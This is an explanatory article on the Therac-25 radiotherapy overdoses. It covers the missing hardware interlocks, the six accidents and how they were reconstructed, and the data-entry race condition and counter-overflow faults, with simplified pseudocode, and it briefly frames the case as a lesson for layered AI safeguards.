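# The Therac-25 overdoses: software faults behind missing hardware interlocks, and what they teach about layered AI safeguards

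## The Therac machines and their safety interlocks

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, sold from late 1982. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it massively overdosed six patients in the United States and Canada. According to *Medical Devices*, a later textbook account, there was no official inquiry into the accidents. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), the standard account, is based on lawsuits, letters and the files of the agencies that regulated the machine.

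The Therac-20, an older AECL machine, had at least one of the same software faults but injured nobody, because separate circuits kept its beam off. Comparing it with the Therac-25 comes close to showing the effects of the same defect with and without a safeguard behind it. This makes the case useful for thinking about any system with layered safeguards, including AI systems.

### Electrons, X-rays and the danger of offering both

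A medical linear accelerator, or linac, speeds up electrons and aims the resulting beam at a tumour. Doctors treat fairly shallow tissue with the electrons themselves. For deeper tissue, the machine drives the electron beam into a metal target, which gives off X-rays. The higher the beam's energy, measured in millions of electron volts (MeV), the deeper in the body the dose peaks, which spares the tissue above. The Therac-25 could deliver electrons at 5 to 25 MeV or X-rays at 25 MeV, so a hospital needed only one machine for both treatments.

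The two treatments need very different beams. A raw electron beam is narrow and concentrated enough to destroy living tissue, so in electron mode scanning magnets spread it over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, the target turns only part of the beam into useful X-rays, and a cone-shaped flattening filter, which evens out the dose across the field, then absorbs much of what is left. To deliver a reasonable dose rate, the machine therefore needs about 100 times the electron current it uses in electron mode.

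If the machine produces the X-ray-mode current while the target and filter are out of the way, the patient receives an electron beam about 100 times too strong. If the scanning magnets are also not spreading the beam, all of it lands on one small spot. Leveson and Turner call a misplaced turntable, the part that carries the target and filter, the basic hazard of dual-mode machines.

Physicists now create this condition on purpose to study FLASH, a technique that delivers radiation at extremely high dose rates. Szpala, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Dosimetry with a clinical linac adapted to FLASH electron beams*, used a linac retired from clinical service and selected its X-ray mode for the much higher beam current. They pulled back the target and replaced the flattening filter with a thin scattering foil. Close to the source, they measured 20,000 grays per second in a spot about 1.5 cm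 wide, compared with about 0.2 grays per second in ordinary treatment. (One gray is 100 rads, the older unit used in the accident reports.) Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-high dose rate electron FLASH beam irradiation using a modified clinical linear accelerator*, also removed the foil and measured 339 grays per second one metre from the source, at least 800 times the conventional rate.

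These machines differ from the Therac-25 and run at different energies, so their numbers give only a sense of scale. The preparation both teams needed is more informative. Szpala and colleagues re-routed the compressed-air system that would otherwise have moved the target and filter back to their normal places. Cho and colleagues mechanically blocked the target and overrode the relevant interlocks in the machine's service mode. On a Therac-25, an operator could reach a similar state from the treatment console without overriding anything.

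### The turntable and its sensors

The Therac-25 carried the equipment for each mode on a turntable, which the computer rotated to the position the treatment required. Besides the two treatment positions, the turntable had a "field light" position, in which a mirror and an ordinary lamp showed the operator where the beam would fall.

| Turntable position | Equipment in the beam path | Beam the machine should produce | Dose monitor |
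|---|---|---|---|
| Electron | Scanning magnets | Low current, 5 to 25 MeV | Ion chamber for electrons |
| X-ray | Target and flattening filter | About 100 times the current, 25 MeV | Ion chamber for X-rays |
| Field light | Stainless steel mirror | None | None |

The computer read the turntable's position as a three-bit number from three microswitches, one for each position. When the turntable reached a position, a fixed stop pressed the matching switch, and a plunger then locked the turntable in place. After the second accident, AECL's engineers found that a single broken switch line could give the computer an ambiguous position code. They also found that the plunger could extend while the turntable was far out of position, which produced another false indication.

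The ion chambers measured the dose. An ion chamber is a small volume of gas between two electrodes: radiation knocks charge loose in the gas, and the charge that the electrodes collect indicates how much radiation has passed. *System Safety*, a teaching page on the website ComputingCases.org, adds that each chamber could measure only the range expected from its own beam. At far higher intensities many of the charges recombine before they reach an electrode, and the reading falls short. A classical model, one of several that Szpala and colleagues fitted to their data, gives the fraction of the true dose that a chamber reports as

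f = ln(1 + u) / u

where u rises in proportion to the dose in each pulse of the beam. When u is 0.1 the chamber reports 95% of the dose. When u is 10 it reports 24%, and when u is 100 less than 5%.

The dose monitor was the obvious safeguard if the Therac-25's turntable was in the wrong position. But Leveson and Turner found that the unscanned high-current beam saturated the monitor's ion chambers, so the console showed a low dose after an enormous one. In the field-light position, the beam path had no chamber, because the designers expected no beam there.

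### From the Therac-6 to the Therac-25

In the early 1970s, AECL partnered with CGR, a French company that already made linacs. Together they built the Therac-6, a 6 MeV machine that produced only X-rays, and later the Therac-20, a 20 MeV machine that produced both X-rays and electrons. Both were versions of older CGR machines, the Neptune and the Sagittaire, with a PDP-11 minicomputer added for convenience. The hardware could run without the computer, had been used clinically without it, and kept the industry's standard safety devices.

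In the mid-1970s AECL developed a "double-pass" design that folded the long path along which a linac accelerates electrons, making the accelerator more compact and cheaper to produce. AECL used this design in the Therac-25, building a hardwired prototype in 1976 and a fully computerised commercial version in late 1982. By then its partnership with CGR had lapsed. Eleven Therac-25s went into service, five in the United States and six in Canada. Unlike its earlier machines, AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the outset and relied on the computer for much of the machine's safety.

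An interlock is a device or check that keeps a machine from operating unless a safe condition holds. A hardware interlock does this without the computer. For example, a switch could cut the beam's power unless the turntable is in the right place, so that no program error could turn the beam on with the turntable out of position. A software interlock is a check in the program, which reads the switch and blocks the "beam on" command if the reading is wrong. It protects the patient only if the program performs the check at the right moment.

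The Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored electron-beam scanning and mechanical interlocks that guarded against unsafe operation. Manufacturers of dual-mode machines had traditionally used electromechanical interlocks to confirm that the turntable and its equipment were in position before treatment began. In the Therac-25, AECL replaced many of these interlocks with software checks, and the same computer that moved the turntable also checked its position.

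Leveson and Turner list the "removal of hardware interlocks" among the causes of the accidents, and later writers have kept the phrase. It is easy to misread. Nobody, as far as the record goes, unscrewed a protective device from a working Therac-25. AECL was designing a new machine and, in the investigators' more careful wording, decided "not to duplicate" all the safety mechanisms that the older ones had. (Whether the 1976 prototype had protections that the commercial version lacked, their account leaves open.)

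The Therac-25 did have some hardware protection. Besides the microswitches, the plunger and the ion chambers, it had an interlock system that cut power to the treatment unit when a piece of hardware malfunctioned. But the computer monitored the interlock system, and the program determined the response to a detected fault. It could keep a treatment from starting, suspend it so that the operator had to reset the whole machine, or only pause it. After a pause, the operator could resume treatment by pressing a single key, up to five times in a row.

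AECL weakened another check before the first machine reached a hospital. Operators set certain values, such as field size, by hand in the treatment room and then typed them at the console. The computer compared the two sets and displayed "verified" if they matched. Operators complained that this took too long, so AECL let them press the return key to copy the treatment-room values instead. A copied value always matched the original, so for those entries the comparison could no longer detect a setting that the operator had got wrong in the room.

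AECL's reasons for relying on software are harder to establish. Leveson and Turner describe a general trend in which companies judge hardware backups not worth the expense or trust software more than hardware. This explanation is plausible but undocumented, because they had no access to AECL's internal records on software development and management. *Accident prevention in radiotherapy*, a review of accidents in the field, contrasts the Therac-25 with other models that had mechanical and electrical interlocks. The practice of relying on software spread in other industries. In *The Therac-25: 30 Years Later*, Leveson wrote that software still often replaced standard hardware backups in aircraft, nuclear power plants and weapon systems, and often controlled the backups that remained.

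Engineers use the term "defence in depth" for protecting against one hazard with several layers, so that harm requires all of them to fail. On the Therac-20, a software error could burn a patient only if the protective hardware failed too. On the Therac-25, the software had become a single point of failure, a component whose failure alone is enough to cause an accident. The software contained many checks, and an operator at one of the clinics testified that her instructors had spoken of "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose seemed virtually impossible. But most of the checks that mattered for the turntable ran in one program on one computer. Leveson and Turner argue that a safety analysis should treat such software as a single component, however many checks it contains.

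### The software

One person wrote the program in PDP-11 assembly language over several years, and left AECL in 1986. Lawyers in one of the lawsuits asked AECL employees about the programmer's education and experience, but none of those questioned knew anything about either. The development produced very little documentation, and AECL kept the code private, so most of the published information about the software comes from the papers AECL filed about its repairs.

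Much of the Therac-25's code was older than the machine. Work on the Therac-6 software began in 1972, and AECL carried over its program structure and some of its subroutines around 1976. The Therac-6 had no electron mode, so AECL's engineers also borrowed electron routines from the Therac-20, as the agreement with CGR allowed. The company seems to have lost track of this. Its quality assurance manager told a customer that the Therac-20 and Therac-25 programs were developed separately from a common base, and was apparently unaware of the shared routines until the investigation of one of the accidents led to the same bug in the Therac-20. Years of safe use on the older machines were little evidence of how the borrowed routines would behave on the new one, because the Therac-20's hardware had protected patients from their errors.

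The program ran on a small operating system that AECL wrote for the machine. Every tenth of a second, a scheduler started a round of tasks, the critical ones first. One critical task took the treatment through its phases, another controlled the electron gun and the machine's movements, and a "housekeeper" task checked the interlocks and limits. Less urgent tasks, such as handling the operator's keyboard, used whatever time was left. Beam monitoring and control shared a processor and memory with jobs like the user interface. In the published debate *Software engineers develop better clinical applications than physicists with coding skills* (Moseley, Park and Wang, 2026), Moseley, who had worked at AECL as a student in 1987, says that all manufacturers separated the two after the accidents.

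The tasks communicated through shared variables, memory locations that any task could read or change. For example, a keyboard task might set a variable to show that the operator had finished typing, and the treatment task would check that variable before moving on. This is safe only if the program controls which task can access a variable and when. The Therac-25 software had no real synchronisation to do this. Testing a variable and then setting it took two steps, and another task could run between them and change the value.

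This left the program open to race conditions, defects in which the outcome depends on the order or timing of events that the program does not control. On the Therac-25, the operator's typing speed could affect whether the machine acted on a correction to the prescription.

Defects like this are hard to find by using the machine because nearly every use goes well. Engineers use the term "latent fault" for a defect that has not yet caused visible harm. The clinic in Tyler, Texas, treated more than 500 patients over two years before a fault in the data-entry code injured anyone there. AECL had tested the software mainly by running the complete machine and had done little testing on a simulator. Its quality assurance manager told customers at a meeting that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but when they pressed him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

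## The six overdoses as Leveson and Turner reconstructed them

Leveson and Turner had no official inquiry to draw on, so they worked from documents such as lawsuit depositions and internal memos of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. They tried to include only what an original document supported and looked for a second source for the more important facts, but they warned that the documents themselves could be wrong. Readers cannot check much of the detail because many of these documents were never public and the paper gives no references for them.

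Two regulators who had dealt with the case, Ed Miller of the FDA and Gordon Symonds of the Canadian government, reviewed a draft of Leveson and Turner's paper, and several of the journal's referees had apparently been close to the accidents. These reviews make factual errors less likely, though they may have biased the account towards the regulators' view. *Therac-25 Case Narrative and Teaching Tools*, a set of university course materials, describes the paper as coming from an expert witness in the cases.

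No court weighed the evidence either. Several patients or their families sued AECL and the clinics, but the parties settled every suit out of court, according to Charles Huff's *A History of the Introduction and Shut Down of Therac-25* (2003). They settled one suit before the lawyers could question the programmer under oath.

The resulting record is very uneven. The two accidents in Tyler, Texas, are the best known, because the operator testified at length and the clinic's physicist ran his own investigation. For the first accident, in Georgia, no record exists of what the console displayed.

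### What the operator saw

The operator worked at a terminal outside the shielded treatment room. When the machine stopped, the screen showed either a "treatment suspend", which required a full reset, or a "treatment pause", after which the operator could resume by pressing P, for "proceed". The operator could therefore judge how serious a fault was mainly by how easy it was to resume treatment.

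Many of the Therac-25's error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which identified a signal channel in the electronics. An FDA reviewer found that the operator's manual did not mention the numbers and that the maintenance manual listed them without explaining them. Nothing in the materials suggested that these malfunctions could put a patient at risk. According to *Medical Devices*, AECL had expected to use the messages only during its own development work.

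Stops were also routine. A therapist at one clinic reported that on some days the machine produced an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions, which staff attributed to underdoses. The operator in Tyler testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, since most had nothing to do with patient safety and a technician or physicist would get the machine running again. Some of the underdoses were real. At a 1986 meeting, users discussed problems that had caused the machine to deliver 10 to 30% too little radiation in both modes. Given this experience, it was reasonable for an operator who saw a low reading to press P.

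The habit was probably not limited to the Therac-25. The *Case Narrative* includes an interview with an anonymous therapist who had worked on an older AECL machine, the Therac-4. She described clinics where operators cleared fault after fault and might deliver one prescribed dose in 12 instalments. She had also heard of operators using jumper cables to override a machine's emergency shutdown. This is one person's account, partly second-hand, but it suggests that people can defeat hardware protection too if it interrupts their work often enough.

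The table gives the doses and the console readings for each accident. A typical single treatment was about 200 rads.

| Accident | Prescribed dose (rads) | Later estimate (rads) | What the console showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennestone, June 1985 | Not reported | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | No record |
| Hamilton, July 1985 | Not reported | 13,000 to 17,000 | "H-tilt", "no dose", treatment pause |
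| Yakima, December 1985 | Not reported | None; much less than in January 1987 | No record |
| Tyler, March 1986 | 180 | 16,500 to 25,000 | "Malfunction 54", 6 of 202 units, treatment pause |
| Tyler, April 1986 | Not reported | About 25,000, from a re-creation | "Malfunction 54" |
| Yakima, January 1987 | 86 | 8,000 to 10,000 | No dose beyond 7 rads from earlier films, treatment pause |

### Three injuries in 1985

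The first known victim was a 61-year-old woman who came to the Kennestone Regional Oncology Center in Marietta, Georgia, on 3 June 1985. She was having electron treatment near her collarbone after breast cancer surgery, on a machine the clinic had used for about six months. When the beam came on, she felt intense heat and told the technician she had been burned. The technician replied that this was not possible. Her skin felt warm but had no mark on it yet.

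The area reddened and swelled, her shoulder seized up, and she went into hospital in severe pain. Her oncologist at first attributed the redness to her disease or to a normal reaction, and her doctors kept sending her back to the same machine. According to the *Case Narrative*, she refused further treatment when the skin began to break down. About two weeks after the accident, Tim Still, the Kennestone physicist, noticed a matching burn on her back, as though the beam had gone through her.

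Still's later estimate was one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, and he did not believe that less than 8,000 could have caused the injury. About 500 rads to the whole body kills half of the people exposed, but a patient can survive far more to a small area. The clinic's director of radiation oncology said the staff were confused because they had never seen an overdose of that size. The woman lost her breast and the use of her arm and shoulder, and remained in constant pain. The machine's printout feature was off at the time, so there was no printed record of the treatment to check.

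The second accident happened about seven weeks later, on 26 July, at the Ontario Cancer Foundation's clinic in Hamilton. A 40-year-old woman was having her 24th Therac-25 treatment for cervical cancer. After five seconds the machine shut down and displayed "H-tilt", a treatment pause and a dose reading of "no dose". The operator pressed P, and the same thing happened. She kept pressing P until the machine suspended treatment by itself after the fifth attempt. A hospital technician found nothing wrong, and the clinic treated six more patients that day.

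The patient described an electric tingling in her hip. She returned three days later with burning, pain and swelling, and the clinic took the machine out of service. She died on 3 November. According to the autopsy, an extremely virulent cancer killed her, but the radiation damage would have required a total hip replacement had she lived. An AECL technician estimated her dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

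AECL suspected that one of the turntable's microswitches had failed briefly. It could not reproduce the failure, but it modified the switches on its machines. Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State received the modification in September 1985. In December, a woman treated there developed parallel red stripes on her right hip. The hospital's staff took some time to recognise the reaction as abnormal, and she continued treatment on the machine until 6 January.

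The staff considered several causes for the stripes. The slots in the machine's blocking trays, which hold shielding in the beam, could have produced them, but the hospital had already thrown the trays away and could not reconstruct how they had been arranged. The staff also considered a reaction to chemotherapy, but that should have appeared at her other treatment sites as well. When they learned that she slept with a heating pad, they X-rayed it and found that its wires did not match the stripes. They also asked AECL, which ruled out the machine, and they recorded the cause as unknown.

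The hospital re-examined her only after a second accident at Yakima, in 1987. She had a chronic skin ulcer, dead tissue under the skin and constant pain. Surgeons repaired the damage with skin grafts, and Leveson and Turner reported in 1993 that she was alive, with minor disability and some scarring. The staff inferred that her dose had been much lower than the second Yakima patient's, because her reaction was milder and the tissue took six to eight months to die.

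### Tyler, March and April 1986

On 21 March 1986 a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth treatment after surgery to remove a tumour from his back. He was prescribed 180 rads of 22 MeV electrons over an area of 10 by 17 cm. The operator, who was experienced and typed quickly, noticed that she had entered "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common slip because most of her patients received X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. The screen showed the settings as "verified" and the beam as ready, and she pressed B to turn it on.

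The machine stopped after a moment and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a treatment pause. A sheet attached to the machine described this only as a "dose input 2" error, which an AECL technician later testified meant that the dose was either too high or too low. The dose display suggested it was too low, showing only 6 monitor units, the machine's units of radiation dose, of the 202 the operator had requested. She pressed P, and the machine stopped again with the same message and the same low reading.

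In the treatment room, the patient had felt a thump and heat on his back, like an electric shock or hot coffee, and had heard a buzzing sound. After eight ordinary treatments, he knew something was wrong. He was getting up to find help when the second burst came, and this time he felt the shock in his arm. The video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken, so the operator did not know this was happening until he pounded on the door.

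A doctor saw intense reddening of the man's skin but suspected only an electric shock, and the clinic treated other patients on the machine for the rest of the day. Later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, on a spot about 1 cm across. Over the following weeks he lost the use of his left arm, then of both legs and his voice. He died of complications from the overdose five months after the accident.

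Two AECL engineers ran the machine for a day without reproducing Malfunction 54. They suggested an electrical fault, but an independent engineering firm tested for one and found none. The clinic put the machine back into service on 7 April.

Four days later the same operator was treating a man with skin cancer on the side of his face. She again typed the wrong mode, corrected it and turned on the beam. The machine shut down within seconds with Malfunction 54, and she heard a loud noise over the repaired intercom, then her patient moaning. This time she ran into the room instead of pressing P. He told her his face felt as if it were on fire, and later described a flash of light and a sizzling sound like frying eggs. He became disoriented, fell into a coma, and died on 1 May. The autopsy found acute radiation injury to his right temporal lobe and brain stem.

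### How Hager reproduced Malfunction 54

Fritz Hager, the Tyler clinic's physicist, took the machine out of service at once and tried to reproduce the failure. The Therac-25 kept no record of the keystrokes, but the operator remembered exactly what she had done, and the two of them repeated it at the console until Malfunction 54 reappeared. A defect in the data-entry code caused the overdose only when the operator corrected the prescription within about eight seconds.

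Hager wrote down the procedure, which the *Case Narrative* reprints:

1. Set the machine up in the treatment room for an electron treatment.
2. At the console, enter X for the mode. The machine fills in an energy of 25 MeV.
3. Enter a dose of 200 and a time of 0.8 minutes, and use the return key to run quickly to the bottom of the screen.
4. Immediately move the cursor back to the top, change X to E and the energy from 25 to 10, and return to the bottom.
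5. Wait for the "beam ready" message and turn the beam on.

For three or four seconds, the console showed no dose. The dose rate then appeared for one cycle and dropped to zero, the dose counters moved by 6 units, and the console displayed Malfunction 54. Hager noted that by then the machine had delivered about 25,000 rads of 25 MeV electrons, instead of the 10 MeV electrons specified on the screen.

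Hager needed practice before he could type fast enough to trigger the fault at will. AECL's engineers failed to reproduce it until he told them that speed mattered. They then produced a similar malfunction on their own machine. A tester working slowly and methodically was therefore less likely to find the fault than an operator who had entered hundreds of prescriptions. These reproductions are the strongest evidence on the accidents because two groups triggered the same failure on two machines by following a known sequence of steps.

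Hager's measurements also show how an enormous dose could produce a low reading. His first reading was about 804 rads, but he realised that his ion chamber had saturated. After adjusting his equipment he could say only that the dose was above 4,000 rads. On its own machine, AECL measured 25,000 rads at the centre of the field.

In the Tyler accidents, the Therac-25's own ion chambers saturated in the same way, because an unscanned beam hit them at the current meant for X-rays. In the March accident, the console showed about 3% of the prescribed dose, but the patient had received roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose.

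The program had no warning for a saturated chamber, so the console never displayed this sign of the overdose. An AECL engineer later explained that the frying sound the second patient heard was the chambers saturating.

A safeguard acted in these accidents, but too late. Besides adding up the dose, the machine monitored the size of each pulse from the ion chambers and shut off the high voltage after three high readings in a row. This took about 0.3 seconds, long enough for a fatal dose at the beam's intensity. The machine then reported the stop as a pause, and the operator could fire the beam again by pressing one key. Operators did so in three of the four accidents for which a console record exists. In Hamilton, the machine required a reset only after five attempts.

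### Yakima, January 1987

The last of the six accidents took place on 17 January 1987, again at Yakima. A man with terminal cancer was to receive 86 rads: two brief exposures of 4 and 3 rads to make films that would confirm his position, then 79 rads of X-rays. After the two films, the operator went into the room and turned the turntable to the field-light position to check the alignment. He then gave the "set" command that should have returned the turntable to its treatment position, but he was not certain whether he had used a button in the room or the console. He also left a film under the patient by mistake.

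The console showed "beam ready", and the operator turned the beam on. The console displayed no dose or dose rate, and after five or six seconds the machine paused with a message that he may not have had time to read. He pressed P. The machine paused again, this time giving the reason as "flatness", meaning the evenness of the beam. He heard the patient speak over the intercom but could not make out the words, so he went in, and the man told him he felt burning in his chest. The console still showed only the 7 rads from the two films.

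A burn appeared over the whole treatment area later that day. Four days later it had turned into stripes that matched the slots in the blocking tray, much like the unexplained stripes of a year earlier.

AECL's first tests suggested that the machine was working perfectly. Meanwhile, the hospital's physicist put a fresh film in the beam and made two exposures at X-ray settings with the turntable in the field-light position. The result appeared to match the film that the operator had mistakenly left under the patient. That film was the first physical record of the beam from any of the accidents. It indicated that the electron beam had come on with only the mirror in its path, and no target or filter. AECL then found a software defect that could explain this, different from the one behind the Tyler accidents.

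The field-light position had no ion chamber, so the missing dose can be explained without saturation. AECL's preliminary measurements under these conditions gave 4,000 to 5,000 rads for each exposure, so the operator's use of the P key probably doubled the dose to between 8,000 and 10,000 rads. The patient died in April, and Leveson and Turner attribute his death to complications related to the overdose. His survivors sued, alleging that the overdose had shortened his life and caused him needless pain.

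### How far the case reports can be trusted

All the dose figures are estimates. The Kennestone figure is Still's judgment after the event. The Tyler and second Yakima figures come from re-creating the fault, which is better evidence but does not measure what reached the patient. When different clinics simulated the malfunctions, the doses varied enormously because the software set very different starting pulse rates on different machines, so one machine could deliver many more pulses than another in the 0.3 seconds before shutoff. The overdoses themselves are not in doubt, since even Still's lower limit for Kennestone is 40 times a typical treatment.

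The causes are less certain. Investigators tied a specific software defect to only three of the accidents, the two in Tyler and the second in Yakima. There is good circumstantial evidence of a software defect at Hamilton. The "no dose" reading and the shutdown after five seconds resemble the second Yakima accident, and Miller of the FDA wrote in January 1987 that the same situation had probably occurred in both places. Leveson and Turner also thought a software error was more likely than a failed microswitch. The stripes link the first Yakima injury to the second and show that radiation passed through a slotted tray, but they don't explain why there was too much of it.

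The cause of the Kennestone overdose is the hardest to determine. The patient was receiving electron treatment, as in Tyler, and AECL's quality control manager testified that a "cursor up" problem had occurred in the service mode of the Kennestone machine in early 1985. That sounds like the Tyler fault, but Leveson and Turner could not establish a connection. Unknown defects in the program could also have caused any of the three unexplained accidents.

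There were six known accidents, but others may have gone unreported. US rules at the time required manufacturers and importers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries to the FDA. A US government study found that the agency learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions that occurred in hospitals. The first Yakima injury entered the record only because a second patient at the same hospital developed similar stripes. A milder overdose at a clinic with no second accident could easily have been mistaken for a bad skin reaction.

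Published death tolls range from three to six. The *Case Narrative* counts three deaths, those of the two men in Tyler and the second Yakima patient. Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) gives four killed and two with lifelong injuries, which is consistent with adding the Hamilton patient. The counts differ partly because the Hamilton patient and the second Yakima patient both had advanced cancer, so it is unclear whether the machine caused their deaths. A strict count would include only the two Tyler deaths, while counting everyone who died within months of an overdose gives four.

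Higher death tolls are harder to defend, because Leveson and Turner report no death in the Kennestone case and the first Yakima patient was still alive when they published their investigation. SEBoK's *Medical Radiation*, an article in an online reference work for systems engineers, puts the toll at five, and Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25*, a University of Texas teaching page, attributes six deaths to the malfunctions.

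## The software faults, step by step

Two defects in the Therac-25's data-entry code explain the Tyler accidents, and a defect in the turntable check probably explains the second Yakima accident. The descriptions of these defects come from AECL, which wrote them for the FDA while seeking approval for its repairs. Leveson and Turner rewrote AECL's text for clarity and condensed the data-entry code into pseudocode, an outline of a program in near-ordinary language. They warned that the result still left questions open. *Medical Devices* repeats the pseudocode and the warning.

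### How the data-entry code worked

Three of the program's tasks matter for the Tyler accidents. The keyboard handler processed what the operator typed. A task called Treat took the treatment through its phases and sent the beam settings to the hardware. A task called Hand turned the turntable.

The three tasks shared a two-byte variable called MEOS, short for "mode/energy offset". When the operator entered a mode and an energy, the keyboard handler encoded them and stored the result in MEOS. Hand read the low byte and turned the turntable to the matching position. Treat read the high byte and used it to look up the beam settings in a table. The two tasks read their bytes at different times, and Leveson and Turner found no sign of a check that the turntable position matched the beam settings.

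Treat tracked the current phase in a variable called Tphase. In phase 1 it repeatedly ran a subroutine called Datent, for "data entry". Once the operator had finished, Datent changed Tphase to 3, and Treat moved on to a phase called Set-Up Test.

Datent used a shared yes-or-no variable, the completion flag, to tell whether the operator had finished. The keyboard handler switched the flag on when the cursor reached the command line, the field at the bottom right of the screen where the operator typed commands such as B for "beam on".

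Datent sent the corresponding settings to the hardware as soon as MEOS contained a mode and an energy, without waiting for the completion flag. An operator who typed "x" supplied both at once, because the program filled in 25 MeV, the only X-ray energy. Datent then called a second subroutine, Magnet, to set the bending magnets, which steer the beam. Setting them all took about eight seconds, because Magnet called a third subroutine, Ptime, to wait for each magnet to settle.

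In simplified form, the three subroutines worked like this:

```
DATENT
  if MEOS contains a mode and an energy:
      look up the beam settings for the high byte
      send the settings to the hardware
      run MAGNET
      if MAGNET stopped early because of an edit: return
  if the completion flag is on: Tphase = 3
  return

MAGNET
  switch the bending-magnet flag on
  for each bending magnet:
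      set the magnet
      run PTIME
      if PTIME stopped early because of an edit: return
  return

PTIME
  until the waiting time is over:
      if the bending-magnet flag is on
         and the operator has changed the mode or energy:
             stop waiting
  switch the bending-magnet flag off      <-- too early
  return
```

The code allowed for the operator changing the prescription during the eight seconds. If Ptime detected a change, it stopped waiting, and Magnet and Datent stopped too. Tphase was still 1, so Treat ran Datent again from the beginning, using the new contents of MEOS.

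But Ptime checked for edits only while the bending-magnet flag was on, and it switched that flag off at the end of its first run. It therefore missed any edits made while the remaining magnets settled.

How long the check lasted depends on the number of magnets, which Leveson and Turner give only as "several". Buckleton, Bright and colleagues (2022) put it at two in *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing*, a paper about finding faults in forensic DNA software. If the delays were equal, the program could detect an edit for the first four seconds with two magnets, or the first two seconds with four.

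### A correction within eight seconds

The table below follows an operator who types "x" by mistake and corrects it to "e", as the operator in Tyler did. The order of events and the total of about eight seconds come from Leveson and Turner. The individual times and the assumption of four magnets taking two seconds each are illustrative.

| Seconds | Operator | MEOS | Beam settings sent by Treat | Turntable position set by Hand | Bending-magnet flag | Completion flag |
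|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Types x | X-ray, 25 MeV | X-ray, 25 MeV | X-ray | On | Off |
| 2.0 | Presses return to fill the other fields | X-ray, 25 MeV | X-ray, 25 MeV | X-ray | Off | Off |
| 3.0 | Reaches the command line | X-ray, 25 MeV | X-ray, 25 MeV | X-ray | Off | On |
| 4.0 | Moves the cursor back up | X-ray, 25 MeV | X-ray, 25 MeV | X-ray | Off | On |
| 5.5 | Changes x to e and 25 to 10 | Electron, 10 MeV | X-ray, 25 MeV | Electron | Off | On |
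| 7.0 | Returns to the command line | Electron, 10 MeV | X-ray, 25 MeV | Electron | Off | On |
| 8.0 | Waits for "beam ready" | Electron, 10 MeV | X-ray, 25 MeV | Electron | Off | On |

The beam settings and the turntable position stop matching at 5.5 seconds. Hand reads the new low byte of MEOS and turns the turntable to the electron position. Treat is still in the Magnet subroutine, waiting for the third magnet, and Ptime no longer checks for edits. At 8 seconds Magnet finishes normally. Because the completion flag is on, Datent sets Tphase to 3 and does not run again.

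The X-ray settings remain active. When the operator presses B, the accelerator produces 25 MeV electrons at roughly 100 times the current used for electron treatment. The turntable has moved the target and flattening filter out of the beam's path, so the electrons reach the patient directly. The screen shows the corrected prescription, electrons at 10 MeV, which matches Hager's notes from Tyler.

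An extremely fast correction was safe. If the operator had made the correction after 1.5 seconds, Ptime would still have been checking for edits, and Datent would have started again with the electron settings. But an operator first had to notice the mistake and move the cursor back up from the bottom of the screen, which probably took longer than the first magnet needed to settle.

By the same logic, correcting "e" to "x" would have sent the weak electron-mode beam through the X-ray target and filter. The patient would have received far too little radiation, and staff would have had little reason to suspect the editing code because the machine often delivered low doses.

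### The completion flag

The completion flag also had a defect. It turned on when the cursor reached the command line, and it stayed on if the operator then moved the cursor away to edit something.

Suppose Ptime had checked for edits throughout the eight seconds. An operator types "x", reaches the command line at 3 seconds, moves the cursor back up at 7.5 seconds and changes "x" to "e" at 9 seconds. When Magnet finishes at 8 seconds, the operator has not changed anything yet, so Ptime has no edit to detect. The completion flag is on, so Datent changes Tphase to 3 while the operator is still editing. One second later, Hand turns the turntable to the electron position, but the beam settings stay set for X-rays.

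AECL therefore needed two repairs. For one, it moved the instruction that clears the bending-magnet flag from the end of Ptime to the end of Magnet, so that the software would keep checking for edits until all the magnets were set. With this repair, Ptime would have detected the change shown at 5.5 seconds in the table, and Datent would have started again.

AECL also added a shared variable, which the keyboard handler switched on whenever the cursor was away from the command line. While it was on, Datent left Tphase at 1. This handled the case where the operator started editing at 7.5 seconds.

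These changes addressed the two defects but kept the design that had made them possible. The tasks still communicated through shared variables, and the program still tested a variable and acted on the result in separate steps. In principle, an operator could still move the cursor between Datent's test of the new variable and its change to Tphase, although that gap would last a tiny fraction of a second. The repairs also added no check that the beam settings matched the turntable position.

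Before the Tyler accidents, AECL had twice thought it had fixed a possibly related fault, the "cursor up" problem found in service mode at Kennestone and one other clinic. The problem had come up in early 1985 and again that summer.

### The counter behind the second Yakima accident

The Yakima fault occurred after data entry, in the Set-Up Test phase. Treat ran Set-Up Test repeatedly while it waited for the machine and the operator to be ready. During this phase, the operator might be in the treatment room lining up the patient, with the turntable in the field-light position. The program was supposed to block the beam until the turntable had left that position.

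The check involved two shared variables. F$mal recorded faults, and its bit 9 stood for a turntable in the wrong position. Treatment could go ahead only if F$mal was zero. Class3 determined whether the program checked the turntable at all. In simplified form:

```
SET-UP TEST   (run by Treat)
  Class3 = Class3 + 1
  if F$mal = 0: Tphase = 2        (set-up is done)
  otherwise: run SET-UP TEST again

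LMTCHK        (run by the housekeeper task)
  if Class3 is not 0: run CHKCOL

CHKCOL
  if the turntable is in the wrong position: switch on bit 9 of F$mal
  otherwise: switch off bit 9 of F$mal
```

The program used Class3 as a yes-or-no variable. Zero meant that the turntable needed no check, and any other value meant that it did. On every pass, the program added 1 to the existing value, although setting it to 1 would have been enough.

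Class3 was one byte long, so it could hold values from 0 to 255. Adding 1 to 255 (11111111 in binary) gives 100000000, which has nine digits, and a byte keeps only the last eight. Class3 therefore returned to 0 on every 256th pass, which made the housekeeper task skip the turntable check.

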